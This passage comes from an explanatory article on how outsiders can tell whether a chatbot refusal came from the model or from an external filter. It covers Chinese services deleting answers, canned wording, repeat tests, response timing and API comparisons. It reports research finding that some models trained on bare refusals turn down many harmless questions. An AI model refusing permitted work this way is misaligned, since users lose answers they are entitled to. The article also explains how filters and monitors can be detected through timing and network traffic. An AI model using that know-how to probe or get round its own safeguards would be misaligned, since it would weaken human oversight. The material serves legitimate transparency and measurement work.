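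Output blocks were much less consistent. Of 349 questions blocked during the answer, only 29 were blocked at that stage in all five runs. (The total exceeds 240 because it evidently counts a question once for each service that blocked it.) Output blocks probably vary because the model's answer to the same question changes from run to run. Chance affects which facts the model mentions and how it phrases them, so one answer may contain something the filter flags while the next does not.

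The exceptions support this explanation. DeepSeek blocked its answers to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of five runs in every language, and almost any correct answer to that question names Xi Jinping. Baidu-Chat blocked its answers just as consistently when asked about the sources of tension between the United States and China. Answers to that question tend to mention territorial disputes in the South China Sea.

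A user who sees an answer vanish, asks again and gets a full reply shouldn't conclude that the first deletion was a glitch. One complete answer also doesn't show that a service has no output filter for the subject. Results can vary by language too, as when Qwen blocked two questions about disputed sovereignty on input when they were asked in English but usually answered them in full in Chinese.

### Other reasons for missing text

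When a refusal replaces an answer that has already appeared, an external filter is by far the most likely explanation. An answer that stops partway is much weaker evidence of a filter, because several ordinary faults can also cut an answer off.

If the connection fails, the stream ends and the partial answer usually stays on the screen, perhaps with an error message and a retry button. Pressing the button may clear the fragment, which can look like a deletion, but a new attempt at an answer should follow. The wording of an error can wrongly suggest a connection problem. Qwen's message about the leader of China had "an issue connecting to Qwen2.5-Max" in its first line, before the content warning.

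An answer that reaches its maximum length also breaks off, often mid-sentence, but the text remains and the user can generally ask the chatbot to continue. In an API, the finish reason identifies this case.

A filter may cause a stream to pause even if it has found nothing wrong. If a service holds back each stretch of text until the filter has checked it, the answer will arrive in bursts, and the gaps can look like a fault or a block. In the forum thread *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a participant discussing a stalled stream quotes Microsoft's description of buffering.

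A filter can apparently cut an answer short without the answer being labelled as filtered. Eley (2024), in *Why does the chat completion API response stop early*, reported that GPT-4's answers on Azure stopped short after he added a custom filter in asynchronous mode. The finish reason was "stop", the label for a normal ending. When he switched the filter to the default mode, the answers were complete again. The problem seemed to arise only when the model drew on his own data through Azure's search service. This is one developer's report from June 2024, and the cause may have been a bug. But changing only the filter's mode was a good test, and it linked the missing text to the filter.

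The main worry with Baidu-Chat is that a display fault, such as a slow browser, could explain why the page failed to show an answer the server had sent in full. Ablove and colleagues rejected this explanation because the answers to particular questions went missing repeatedly. This argument is sound for the 13 Baidu-Chat questions blocked during the answer in all five runs. It is weaker for a question whose answer went missing only once, because a page fault remains possible.

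Some removals are part of an app's normal design. For example, an app may fold away the model's reasoning once the answer starts. A company could also give its model a command for withdrawing an answer, much as Anthropic gave Claude one for ending a conversation, and a deletion made with that command would count as a model refusal. The Chinese services' traffic doesn't point to anything like this, since DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen sent errors that referred to content filtering or data inspection.

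A user can often settle the question by recording the response as it arrives. A screen recording preserves text that is visible for only a second or two. The developer tools in most web browsers can show the stream if the user opens them before asking. Half an answer followed by a filter error is strong evidence that a filter blocked the output. If the stream ends without one, a fault becomes more likely.

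### Why a deletion doesn't reveal the rule

The last words on the screen before an answer disappears may not have set off the filter. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek in Chinese to list China's Nobel laureates. The names of several scientists appeared, but the entire text vanished as the chatbot started on "Liu…", apparently for the imprisoned writer Liu Xiaobo. The group saw the same thing when it asked for a comparison of Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin, and concluded that the mention of Xi had clearly caused the block.

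Liu Xiaobo's name is a plausible trigger, but the filter can't be blocking "Liu" alone, because it is one of the most common surnames in China and blocking it would delete huge numbers of harmless answers. The server may have sent the full name before the page finished displaying it, or the filter may have reacted to something earlier in the list.

A deletion can come well after the text suspected of triggering it, as one user's account shows. Ludditus' *Trying to understand the stupid Chinese AI censorship* (2025) describes a DeepSeek answer about APT31, a hacking group that the Czech government had linked to Chinese intelligence. The answer mentioned human rights in Xinjiang and Hong Kong near the beginning, and later said that the group targeted critics of Beijing. Two more sentences and three web addresses then appeared before DeepSeek deleted everything. The blogger wondered whether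 the filter added up a score over the whole answer or was just slow.

Either explanation would fit how known filters work. Microsoft's asynchronous filter can be 1,000 characters behind the text. A filter like Anthropic's exchange classifier also takes the user's question into account, so there may be no single word that triggered the removal.

Chinese services keep lists of forbidden words. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* explains that developers must maintain at least 10,000 keywords. The lists aren't public, but they probably include the names of leaders and places such as Tibet and Taiwan. However, Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* concludes from tests in November 2025 that DeepSeek's deletions depended on the meaning of the text, though it acknowledges that the existence of a separate moderation system is an inference.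 Both accounts can be true, since a service can run a word list and a classifier together, and the user would see the same deletion from either.

Repeated tests narrow down what triggered a deletion more than a single deletion does. DeepSeek persistently blocked answers about China's leader, so Xi's name is a plausible trigger. But those answers probably had other things in common, such as references to the Communist Party, and any of them could have contributed. Baidu-Chat's answer on the Cultural Revolution also contained several possible triggers, since it called Mao the country's absolute ruler and described the Party as more authoritarian under him.

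### Changes since March 2025

The services changed while Ablove and colleagues were studying them. Alibaba opened Qwen to the public, after offering it only through a console for businesses. Baidu-Chat began hosting DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, so a refusal there could now involve one company's model and another's filter. The researchers warn that the leaks of blocked text may not last. A company could stop them by checking each part of an answer before sending it, and outsiders would then no longer see answers being deleted or find the blocked text in the traffic.

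DeepSeek still hadn't done so by late 2026. For AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026), testers put six questions about feminism in China to nine models, four of them Chinese, on the night of 17 November. They asked in Spanish and Chinese, and twice saw text appear and then vanish. In one case, they asked DeepSeek in Spanish whether Weibo, a Chinese social network, and other platforms delete feminist posts or accounts. DeepSeek found 29 search results, opened five pages and began to summarise them, noting that China's internet regulator had targeted the promotion of "extreme feminism" in its clean-up campaigns. Soon afterwards, all of this was replaced by almost the same canned message that Meyer had seen in January 2025.

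The text that disappeared this time was the model's reasoning, which DeepSeek displays while the model works. It suggests that the model was preparing a factual answer, since it had written that the question called for "factual and balanced information". But the model might still have declined or repeated the government's position. The testers watched the screen and didn't report recording the traffic, so it is unclear whether the filter reacted to the reasoning, the search results or the first words of an answer they never saw. They have the deleted text only because they saved the page a few seconds after sending the question.

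## Fixed wording and repeated refusals

Unless an answer appears and then vanishes, an app user has little evidence except the wording of the refusal. Many users suspect a filter if the wording sounds canned, which is reasonable because filters and models usually produce refusals in different ways.

After a filter block, the service usually shows the same canned message whatever the user asked, as DeepSeek did for questions about Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs. A company could store twenty such messages and pick one at random, but a tester who kept asking would soon see repeats.

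A model builds each refusal token by token. At every step it gives each possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The software then draws a token according to these probabilities. One different word near the start changes the scores at every later step, so two refusals of the same request can soon diverge.

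Repeated wording is more informative when the refusal is long. Suppose the model's most likely token has a probability of 95% at every step. A 10-token refusal then comes out in its most likely wording with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. For an 80-token refusal, the probability is 0.95⁸⁰, or about 0.02. A model with this level of randomness is therefore unlikely to write the same long paragraph twice, though it could easily repeat "I can't help with that".

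### Signs in the wording

Four features of a refusal make a canned message more likely:

- **Identical text across unrelated requests.** The same sentence after a question about chemistry and a question about song lyrics is better evidence than the same sentence after one question asked twice, because a model usually adapts its refusal to the subject.
- **The wrong language or tone.** Stored text is a likely explanation if a question in Portuguese gets a refusal in English, or if a playful storytelling assistant suddenly sounds like a bank. The right language shows little, since a company can store translations.
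- **No mention of the request.** A stored sentence has to suit every blocked request, so it can't refer to the details of any of them.
- **Interface styling.** A coloured box or a pop-up comes from the app's software.

The value of these signs depends on how the model normally refuses. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the replies. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. If a service's canned message never gives a reason, a refusal without one has a likelihood ratio in favor of a filter of about 1.1 (1/0.92) with GPT-4o, but at least 12 (1/0.08) with Opus 4.6.

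OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4%. A refusal that opens with "Sorry" is now unusual for those companies' models, so it may point to an external filter. An apology is much weaker evidence of a filter with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which apologised in 61% of its refusals, although the smaller Qwen3-8B did so in only 14%.

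To judge whether a refusal sounds like the model, an outsider needs a sample of refusals known to have come from that model. A developer can collect one through an API that reliably labels filter blocks. Without such a sample, the judgment is only an impression.

### Stock refusals learned in training

A model can learn to refuse in nearly fixed words. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes a training scheme that scores refusals. Under this scheme, a "hard refusal" must contain a short apology and a clear statement that the model can't comply, and any reference to the safety policy is marked as undesired. Few sentences meet these conditions, so a model trained this way will tend to settle on a handful. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes instructions for grading refusal styles, with the sample "My apologies, but I'm unable to assist with that." A user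 who saw that sentence in an app could easily mistake it for a filter's message.

Li and colleagues found the habit mostly in older models. GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 usually refused without giving a reason (the Llama models in 68% and 77% of cases), and all three often used wording close to a template. The researchers suggest that cruder safety training may be the cause.

Models can also learn to give stock refusals to harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on bare refusal statements with models whose training examples also gave reasons. The models trained on bare statements answered only about a third to a half of the safe questions in XSTest, which sound dangerous but are harmless. So when several unrelated, harmless questions get the same short refusal, it may come from a filter or from a model that has learned to refuse anything that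 looks alarming with that sentence.

An operator can dictate the wording too. The system prompt of the shop assistant described earlier might tell the model to answer any question that isn't about orders with "I can only help with orders." The refusals would still come from the model, but their text would be identical across unrelated requests and wouldn't mention what the customer asked.

Low temperature makes even long refusals repeat. Halving T in the formula above squares the odds between two tokens. If a token has odds of 19 to 1 over its only alternative (a probability of 95%), its odds become 361 to 1 (99.7%). The chance that the 80-token refusal comes out in its most likely wording then rises from 2% to about 80%.

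*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often models repeat a response word for word at a temperature of 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. It tested four open-weight models directly, without a provider's filter, on 876 harmful requests. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text in all five runs for 73.4% of the requests. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the graphics chips' arithmetic. Identical text from Llama at this setting is therefore almost no evidence of a filter. Varied text at temperature 0 also doesn't show that anyone changed the settings.

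A tester can partly solve the problem by separating the words that decline from the rest of the reply. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) gives a convenient rule for this, which is to copy 4 to 12 consecutive words from the start of the first clause that explicitly refuses. A model with a stock opening may repeat those words in every refusal and then continue differently, perhaps with an alternative that suits the request, whereas a canned message is the same from beginning to end.

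### Refusals written on a filter's behalf

A filter's refusal can also look as if it came from the model. A service could respond to a filter block by asking a language model to write a polite refusal, which would mention the request, match the user's language and vary from one attempt to the next.

Fallback to a second model can have a similar effect, since that model may have written the refusal the user reads. Varied wording is good evidence that some language model wrote the text, but weaker evidence that the model the user chose made the decision.

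Evasive answers are a better sign of the model's own behaviour than varied refusals are. A filter that only blocks or removes text can't add a warning or soften a claim. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) finds that models asked about challenged books mostly adjust their warnings and hedges rather than refuse. Those adjustments are part of the generated text, so they reflect training or instructions.

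An evasive answer doesn't necessarily reflect a deliberate rule. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs in both forms of written Chinese. The answer in simplified characters, used in mainland China, mentioned "some tense relations". The answer in traditional characters, the main form in Taiwan and Hong Kong, described severe surveillance and genocide. The researchers attribute such differences to censored text in the training data, which can make an answer evasive even without a filter or training to refuse.

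### Research on detecting refusals

Researchers have built several programs that recognise refusals. These could help outsiders process thousands of replies, but most were not designed to identify where a refusal came from.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier with five categories: normal answers, ethical refusals, technical refusals, answers with an ethical disclaimer, and answers with a technical disclaimer. It correctly classified 88% of the replies in a separate test set. Pasch then applied it to the nearly 100,000 replies in 49,938 comparisons and found that 2.7% of the replies were ethical refusals and 3.2% were technical refusals.

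These categories describe the reason for a refusal, not whether it came from the model or a filter. Pasch's example of an ethical refusal is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", in reply to a question about hacking a computer. The reply gives no reason, so the label depends on the question, and the classifier receives the first 200 characters of the user's prompt. A filter's canned message in reply to the same question would presumably get the same label.

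Pasch also ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, a safety classifier, and it flagged only 30% of them. An input filter with the same rules would not have caused most of these refusals. This is indirect evidence about their origin, because Pasch used the tool to measure how sensitive the prompts were, and the filters in front of the various models may have had quite different rules.

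*There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of evasive answers, has a similar limitation. The researchers collected over 700,000 replies from 15 models to 1,118 sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages. They call a complete refusal "hard moderation" and an evasive, incomplete or heavily qualified answer "soft moderation". Hard moderation includes empty replies and replies with an error message, so the category mixes probable filter blocks with refusals the model wrote.

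Lipphardt and colleagues trained a classifier on 31,298 examples to detect soft moderation. It flagged 54% of replies, while Gemini flagged 16% and ChatGPT 17% when given the same task. Two people checked over 12,000 classifications and judged that the new classifier had correctly detected soft moderation in 91% of cases. Much of the disagreement between the classifiers seems to come from the definition of soft moderation. In one example, a user calls gay people a burden on society, and Gemini replies that it strongly disagrees and explains why. The researchers count this reply as soft moderation, though many readers would call it an answer.

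They also found that moderated replies had a median length of 398 characters, compared with 906 for the others, and suggested that filters may act early. The lengths alone can't support that, because a refusal is usually shorter than a full answer whether a model or a filter produces it, as they partly acknowledge.

Li and colleagues set aside filter blocks, which made up 2% of their 3,200 replies, but they identified them by an API error rather than by their wording. Any filter block that arrived as ordinary text would have stayed in the data as a model refusal, most likely among those without a reason. The study's categories describe how a request is declined and what justification is given. Similarly, *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts refusals by whether the model lacks an ability or treats the task as improper.

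None of these classifiers uses the text alone to distinguish a model's refusals from a filter's. Someone could train one to do this with refusals from open-weight models run on private machines and labelled filter blocks. It would probably learn the canned messages of particular services and need retraining whenever a company rewrote them.

### The repeat test

Outsiders can also send the same request several times and count the refusals. A model should sometimes answer a borderline request, because it generates words by random sampling. An input filter that checks the same text each time should normally give the same result.

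If a model refuses a request with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it refuses n times out of n with probability pⁿ:

| Model's refusal rate | 5 refusals in 5 | 10 in 10 | 20 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Five refusals in a row are good evidence against a model that refuses half the time, but a model that refuses 80% of the time would refuse five times in a row in about one test out of three. By the usual 5% standard, five refusals out of five are compatible with any refusal rate above about 55%. Twenty out of twenty raises that limit only to about 86%.

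A filter that always blocks the request gives five refusals with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1/p⁵, where p is the model's chance of refusing on each attempt. The ratio is 32 if the model would refuse half the time, about 3 at 80%, and 1.05 at 99%. More attempts help distinguish a filter from a model that refuses inconsistently, but if the model is trained to refuse 99% of the time, even twenty attempts give a ratio of only 1.2.

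Models often refuse the same request every time, even without an external filter. Larsen ran each of his 876 requests 20 times per model, with no filter involved, using four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that fix the random draws). A second language model judged whether each reply refused, complied or did something in between. Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Overall refusal rates ranged from 79% to 93%. These figures imply that every model refused at least half of the requests in all 20 runs. The models were small and most of the requests were plainly harmful, so the proportion could differ for a large commercial model or a milder set of questions.

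How much repeated refusals reveal depends heavily on the subject of the request. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies got the same verdict. He found that 89% of the requests about copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. These groups are rough because he sorted the requests by keyword. Five refusals out of five would be fairly good evidence of a filter if the request was to reproduce song lyrics, but almost no evidence if it was about self-harm.

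The arithmetic also assumes that the attempts are independent. At temperature 0 the runs are nearly identical, so five refusals may provide little more information than one. Repeating a question within a single conversation is also a poor test, because the earlier refusal stays in the model's context and may make another more likely. Starting new conversations avoids this problem, but repeating a dangerous question can still get the account blocked.

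### Refusals that come and go

If a request gets an answer on one attempt and a refusal on the next, the inconsistency may not come from the model. Such mixed results are fairly common. Among Larsen's requests that a model answered at least once, the typical one needed only two attempts to get an answer.

But an output filter can be just as inconsistent, as Ablove and colleagues found, because the text it checks changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model always answers a question about a politician, but 60% of its answers mention a scandal that the filter blocks, so the user sees a refusal 60% of the time. A model that itself refuses 60% of the time, with no filter, gives the same distribution of results. In both cases the chance of three refusals in five attempts is 0.35, so the count has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence for either explanation.

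A mixed result counts against an input filter but doesn't rule one out. If the service searches the web, the results may differ between attempts, so a filter that checks them gets different text. If the filter is a language model that samples its verdicts, it may also give different verdicts on the same text. Larsen's judge shows how this could happen. Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same reply five times for 154 requests, but the judge labelled the identical replies inconsistently for nine of those requests. With Llama's replies, it did so for one request out of 643. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

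When the number of refusals doesn't show whether they came from a model or a filter, their wording often can. For example, a request might get six answers and four refusals in ten attempts at an ordinary temperature. If the four refusals are the same long paragraph, they more likely came from an output filter, and an evaluator who knows the service's stored text can check for an exact match. If they differ and each mentions something in the request, a language model wrote them, most likely the one that gave the six answers. If all four are just "I can't help with that", they could have come from either the model or a filter.

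## Response timing

If a refusal's wording could have come from either a model or a filter, the speed of the reply may help tell them apart, because an input filter can refuse before the model starts processing the prompt.

### Where the time goes

The wait for a complete reply is roughly a sum:

T = T_network + T_filter + T_queue + T_read + (R + N)/v

T_network is the time messages spend travelling to the server and back. T_filter is the time for any filter check that has to finish before the next step, and T_queue is the wait for a free machine. T_read is the time the model needs to process its input (prefill). R is the number of reasoning tokens, which some models generate before replying and many apps don't display. N is the number of tokens in the visible reply, and v is the model's speed in tokens per second.

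Suppose, purely for illustration, that the network takes 0.1 s, a filter check takes 0.1 s where there is one, reading takes 0.5 s, there is no queue, and the model generates 50 tokens a second:

| Event | First text | End |
|---|---|---|
| Input block | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| 40-token model refusal, no filter check | about 0.6 s | 1.4 s |
| Same refusal after 400 tokens of hidden reasoning | about 8.6 s | 9.4 s |
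| Answer cut off by an output filter at 300 tokens | about 0.6 s | 6.6 s |

The input filter's block takes 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 s, because it involves only the network and the filter. The model's short refusal of 40 tokens takes 0.1 + 0.5 + 40/50 = 1.4 s, and 400 tokens of reasoning add 8 s. The answer that the output filter cuts off after 300 tokens stops at 0.1 + 0.5 + 300/50 = 6.6 s, assuming that the filter runs while the model writes and acts at once.

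A very fast refusal is better evidence of its source than a slow one, because a model can generate text only so fast, while almost anything can delay a reply. If a 40-token refusal arrives in 0.2 s and the network takes half of that time, a model that normally generates 50 tokens a second would have had to generate 400 a second. Speed is weaker evidence for a short stock phrase, because the same model could generate "I can't help with that", which is about 7 tokens, in 0.14 s once it had read the request.

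In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) measured response times with an input filter placed in front of a model that analyses computer security alerts. Requests that the filter blocked came back in about 0.5 s, while requests that passed took 10 to 15 s. Each check was a full call to a language model, so a passed request needed three calls in a row (input check, answer, output check) and a blocked one needed only the first.

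That gap is between blocks and answers, though, and a short model refusal would have fallen somewhere inside it. The same experiment also shows that half a second is fast only relative to longer responses. Without the filter, the model typically responded in 0.31 s because its usual response was the single word "NO".

Filters differ in speed by a factor of several hundred. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter that generates one token, allow or block, and typically takes 19 to 25 ms, excluding network time. *Gate AI* (2026) reports a median of 53 ms for a two-stage filter, but about one request in ten reaches the second stage, and the slowest 5% take more than 571 ms. Large language models used as judges are much slower, taking 1.5 to 5.9 s per prompt in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) and up to 8.6 s in *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025)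 when instructed to reason first.

If the input filter were a judge that took 4 seconds, the block in the example would arrive at 4.1 s, long after the 1.4 s refusal from the service with no filter. But a model refusal on the service with the judge would have to wait for the same check and would end at 5.4 s. A block should arrive sooner than a model refusal on the same service, as long as the filter runs before the model and takes about the same time on each request. The useful comparison is therefore with other short replies from the same service, not with a general idea of what counts as quick.

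Classifiers that read the model's activations, such as the probe in Anthropic's system, narrow the timing gap between a filter's block and a model's refusal. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) notes that such a probe needs the model to process the prompt first. In the example, the probe could block the request no earlier than about 0.6 s, when the first word of a model refusal would appear. The block and the refusal would still end at different times.

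### How the text arrives

An outsider can time how the text of a refusal arrives as well as the total delay. A canned message is already written, so the service can send it all at once, while a model's 40-token refusal takes 0.8 s to generate and normally appears bit by bit. Ablove and colleagues used this sign on Doubao, whose stock refusals arrived in one piece.

Engineers keep the two measurements apart. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) defines time to first token as the arrival time of the first token minus the time of sending. It defines time per output token as

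(arrival of last token − arrival of first token)/(n − 1)

where n is the number of tokens. At 50 tokens a second this comes to 20 ms, so the example's refusal should spread over 39 gaps of 20 ms. If a refusal arrives at the same pace as the model's ordinary answers, a language model probably generated it. The pace doesn't show which one, so a fallback model of similar speed would pass the same test.

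The calculation assumes that each piece of the stream holds one token. The researchers set up both systems in the study that way, but other services bundle tokens together, so an outsider has to estimate the token count from the text.

Buffering can reduce or remove the timing difference between a model refusal and a canned message. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a filter that checks text sentence by sentence, where a sentence averages 10 tokens. If a service buffered its text for that filter, a 40-token refusal would arrive in about four bursts. A service that holds the entire reply for checking sends a model refusal in one piece, like a canned message. Many developers also turn streaming off, which has the same effect. An app could also display a canned message letter by letter, so the network traffic is better evidence than the screen.

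If the text arrives all at once, the total delay may still distinguish an input block from a model refusal, but it is much less useful for identifying an output block. For example, if a service hides 300 tokens that its filter rejected, the user might see only a canned sentence after 6.6 s. A reasoning model that thought for 260 tokens and then wrote a 40-token refusal would finish in the same time. The long wait suggests only that something happened between the request and the refusal, not whether the refusal came from the filter or the model.

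### What else changes the delay

Server load is the most common source of error. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) gives a queueing formula in which the response time is 1/(1 − ρ) times the model's own working time, where ρ is the share of capacity in use. At 50% the response takes twice as long, and at 80% five times. The short refusal in the example takes the model 1.3 s of work, so at 80% it would end at 6.6 s, the same time at which the output filter cut off the long answer on an idle system. An input filter on its own machine would skip this queue, so heavy traffic can make input blocks stand out more, unless the filter is also crowded and has its own queue.

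Load also varies with the time of day and the day of the week. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to one hosting platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Traffic peaked in the afternoon and evening, UTC, especially on weekdays. If a tester collects refusals on a Tuesday afternoon and ordinary answers on a Sunday night, the difference in response times may be due mostly to load.

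Other people's requests can interrupt an answer that is already streaming. *Tool Waiting and Re-arrival in Compile-Time-Static LLM Serving* (2026) reports an experiment in which the gap between tokens rose from about 12 ms to about 373 ms when someone else's 2,000-token prompt arrived. The software in that test couldn't read one prompt and continue other answers in the same step, so the effect may be smaller with software that can. Still, a pause in the middle of an answer is poor evidence that a filter was checking it.

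Services often speed up replies by caching the work of reading the beginning of a prompt and reusing it when a later prompt begins the same way. Nixon and colleagues found that time to first token grew mainly with the length of the input, and that reuse shortened that time most for long inputs. *Crossflow* (2026) points out that a long prompt with a stored beginning may need less reading than a shorter new one, so prompt length alone predicts the delay poorly.

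Caching interferes with the repeat test described earlier. If someone sends the same long request five times, the first attempt may be noticeably slower than the other four, although the model refuses all five. In the example, a complete cache hit would remove nearly all of the 0.5 s of reading, and the first word of a model refusal could appear soon after 0.1 s, earlier than the input block. The refusal would still end at about 0.9 s, so the end time is the safer measure in this case.

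Reasoning makes response times harder to interpret even when no filter is involved, because its length varies from one attempt to the next. At 50 tokens a second, every extra 100 tokens of hidden reasoning add 2 s. Of the three popular models that Nixon and colleagues examined closely, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took longest to finish, which fits its long outputs. An outsider who compares a reasoning model's refusals with a non-reasoning model's answers could easily find the refusals slower.

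Filters can also run in parallel with the model, in which case they barely affect the timing of the requests they allow. SentGuard takes 36 ms per check, and an average answer of 160 tokens in 16 sentences takes 3.2 s to generate at the example's speed. Holding back every sentence until it is checked would add 0.58 s by the paper's formula (16 × 0.036). Checking each sentence while the model writes the next adds only the time for the last check, 0.04 s, which nobody would notice from outside.

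*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) measured how much monitors that look for conflicting instructions delay responses. A monitor that ran alongside the model raised the median response time from 46.8 to 54.8 s, while a review after the answer raised it to 69.4 s. A service that shows no extra delay may therefore still have a filter.

A slow filter that runs in parallel with the model can make the two kinds of refusal impossible to tell apart by timing. Suppose an input check takes 2 s, the model starts generating immediately, and the service releases nothing until the check is done. A filter block then arrives at 2.1 s. A model refusal that was ready at 1.4 s is held until the check finishes, so it also arrives at 2.1 s, all at once.

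When a request falls back to another model, the time spent on the declined attempt adds to the delay before the first byte, because Anthropic doesn't send the stream's opening event until the fallback attempt starts. In the example, a 40-token refusal from the fallback model takes 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.5 s, assuming no second filter check. The same refusal from the first model, after its filter let the request through, would take exactly as long. Later turns can skip the declined attempt, so a conversation that speeds up after one slow reply may have involved a fallback, but caching could equally explain the speedup.

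### Short refusals and long answers

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the time a model spends generating reveals that it has refused. It measures success by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of refusals and the share of answers identified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Result |
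|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.955 in one run, with 44 prompts |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs; a third run failed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chance in one run; two other runs failed |
| Mistral-7B | No signal, because refusals were as long as answers |

The result for the small Qwen model is impressive but comes from a single run. Mistral-7B declined only 2 of 22 prompts and answered the rest at full length, so its timing was uninformative. Llama's answers took 90 to 120 s longer than its refusals, but the method still failed because the researchers had to use noisy, indirect measurements to estimate when each reply began and ended. Someone timing their own requests knows both times and would probably have detected a gap that size easily.

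These figures, including the balanced accuracy of 0.955, measure how well response time separates refusals from answers. They don't show how well it identifies a filter block, because every refusal in the experiment came from a model. A model's own short refusal produces a sharp drop in response time, so a tester who takes the drop as proof of a filter will often be wrong.

The same mistake occurred in research that did include filters. *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) uses timing as one part of a combined test. A summary with the same title from Mindgard (2026), the security company behind the work, reports that timing produced some false positives because harmful prompts can shorten an unprotected model's reply.

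### Matched controls

Testers can compare the timing of each refusal with that of a harmless reply of about the same length, from the same model with the same settings. The request for that reply should also be about as long as the refused one. For a 40-token refusal, the tester might ask for a two-sentence apology to a neighbour about a noisy party. If the refusal consistently arrives much sooner than these short replies, the model probably didn't write it.

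In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), researchers received 131 errors while using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b through OpenRouter. As a control, they sent harmless requests such as "Say OK" with the same account key in the same period, and got replies in under a second. That ruled out an outage or a limit on their account, and they concluded that a provider behind OpenRouter was filtering harmful prompts. Their conclusion rests mainly on the error code. The speed of the harmless replies couldn't have shown whether a written refusal came from the model, because "Say OK" calls for a much shorter reply than a typical refusal.

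The tester should send each refused request and its control back to back, in random order, and start a new conversation each time. Sending them back to back means both run under roughly the same load. In one of Song and colleagues' controlled experiments, the baseline drifted within a minute by more than the effect they were measuring. Measurements taken at different times separated the two conditions only moderately (0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), while back-to-back pairs separated them every time. To keep caching from favouring one request, both should have opening words that haven't been sent before, or both should share the same long opening.

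With ten pairs, the simplest analysis is to count how often the refusal was faster. If there were no real difference, the refusal would be faster in all ten pairs with probability 1/2¹⁰, about 0.001, and in at least eight with probability 0.055. A low probability shows only that the times differ, so the size of the gap also matters. A consistent lead of 30 ms, for example, would more likely come from the refusals being a token or two shorter than the controls than from an external filter.

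It is worth plotting all the times, since an average can hide two groups. If half of the refusals end near 0.2 s and half near 1.4 s, the average is 0.8 s, a time at which none of them arrived. Two clusters like these suggest that a filter blocked some of the requests and the model refused the others. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions in this way, using

D = max |F(t) − G(t)|

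where F(t) is the share of refusals that have ended by time t and G(t) is the same share for the controls. D is 0 if the two sets of times match perfectly and 1 if every refusal ends before the first control does.

A developer whose API reliably labels filter blocks can time refusals of known origin. If every known block ends within 0.5 s and none of 20 known model refusals does, the true share of model refusals that fast could still be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as in the repeat test. A new refusal that ends within 0.5 s would then have a likelihood ratio of at least about 7 in favour of a filter block. More timings could raise that figure, but it would apply only to that service, with its current filter and a similar load.

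## The same model in the app, through the API and as open weights

Timing tests can only compare replies from one service. If the same model is available elsewhere, an outsider can test more directly by asking it the same question there. If an app refuses a question that the same model answers on a private machine, something in the app probably caused the refusal.

Outsiders can reach a model in up to four ways: through the developer's app, the developer's API, a third-party host or, if the developer has published the weights, a private machine. The app usually adds the most to the model, such as a system prompt, web search, memory and filters. On a private machine, testers run only the weights and whatever they choose to add. Outsiders can't run a private copy of a closed model such as Claude, so they mainly compare the app with the API.

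| Where the request gets a refusal | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|
| Everywhere, including a private machine | The model refuses by training; in the app, a filter may still act first |
| Only in the app | A filter in the app; the app's system prompt; web search, memory or files; a different model version |
| In the developer's app and API, but not elsewhere | A filter on the developer's servers; a model version that differs from the published weights |
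| Only at one third-party host | The host's filter or system prompt; a compressed or retrained copy; wrong chat formatting |
| Through the API but not in the app | A fallback model that answers in the app; search results or a system prompt that make an answer more likely |

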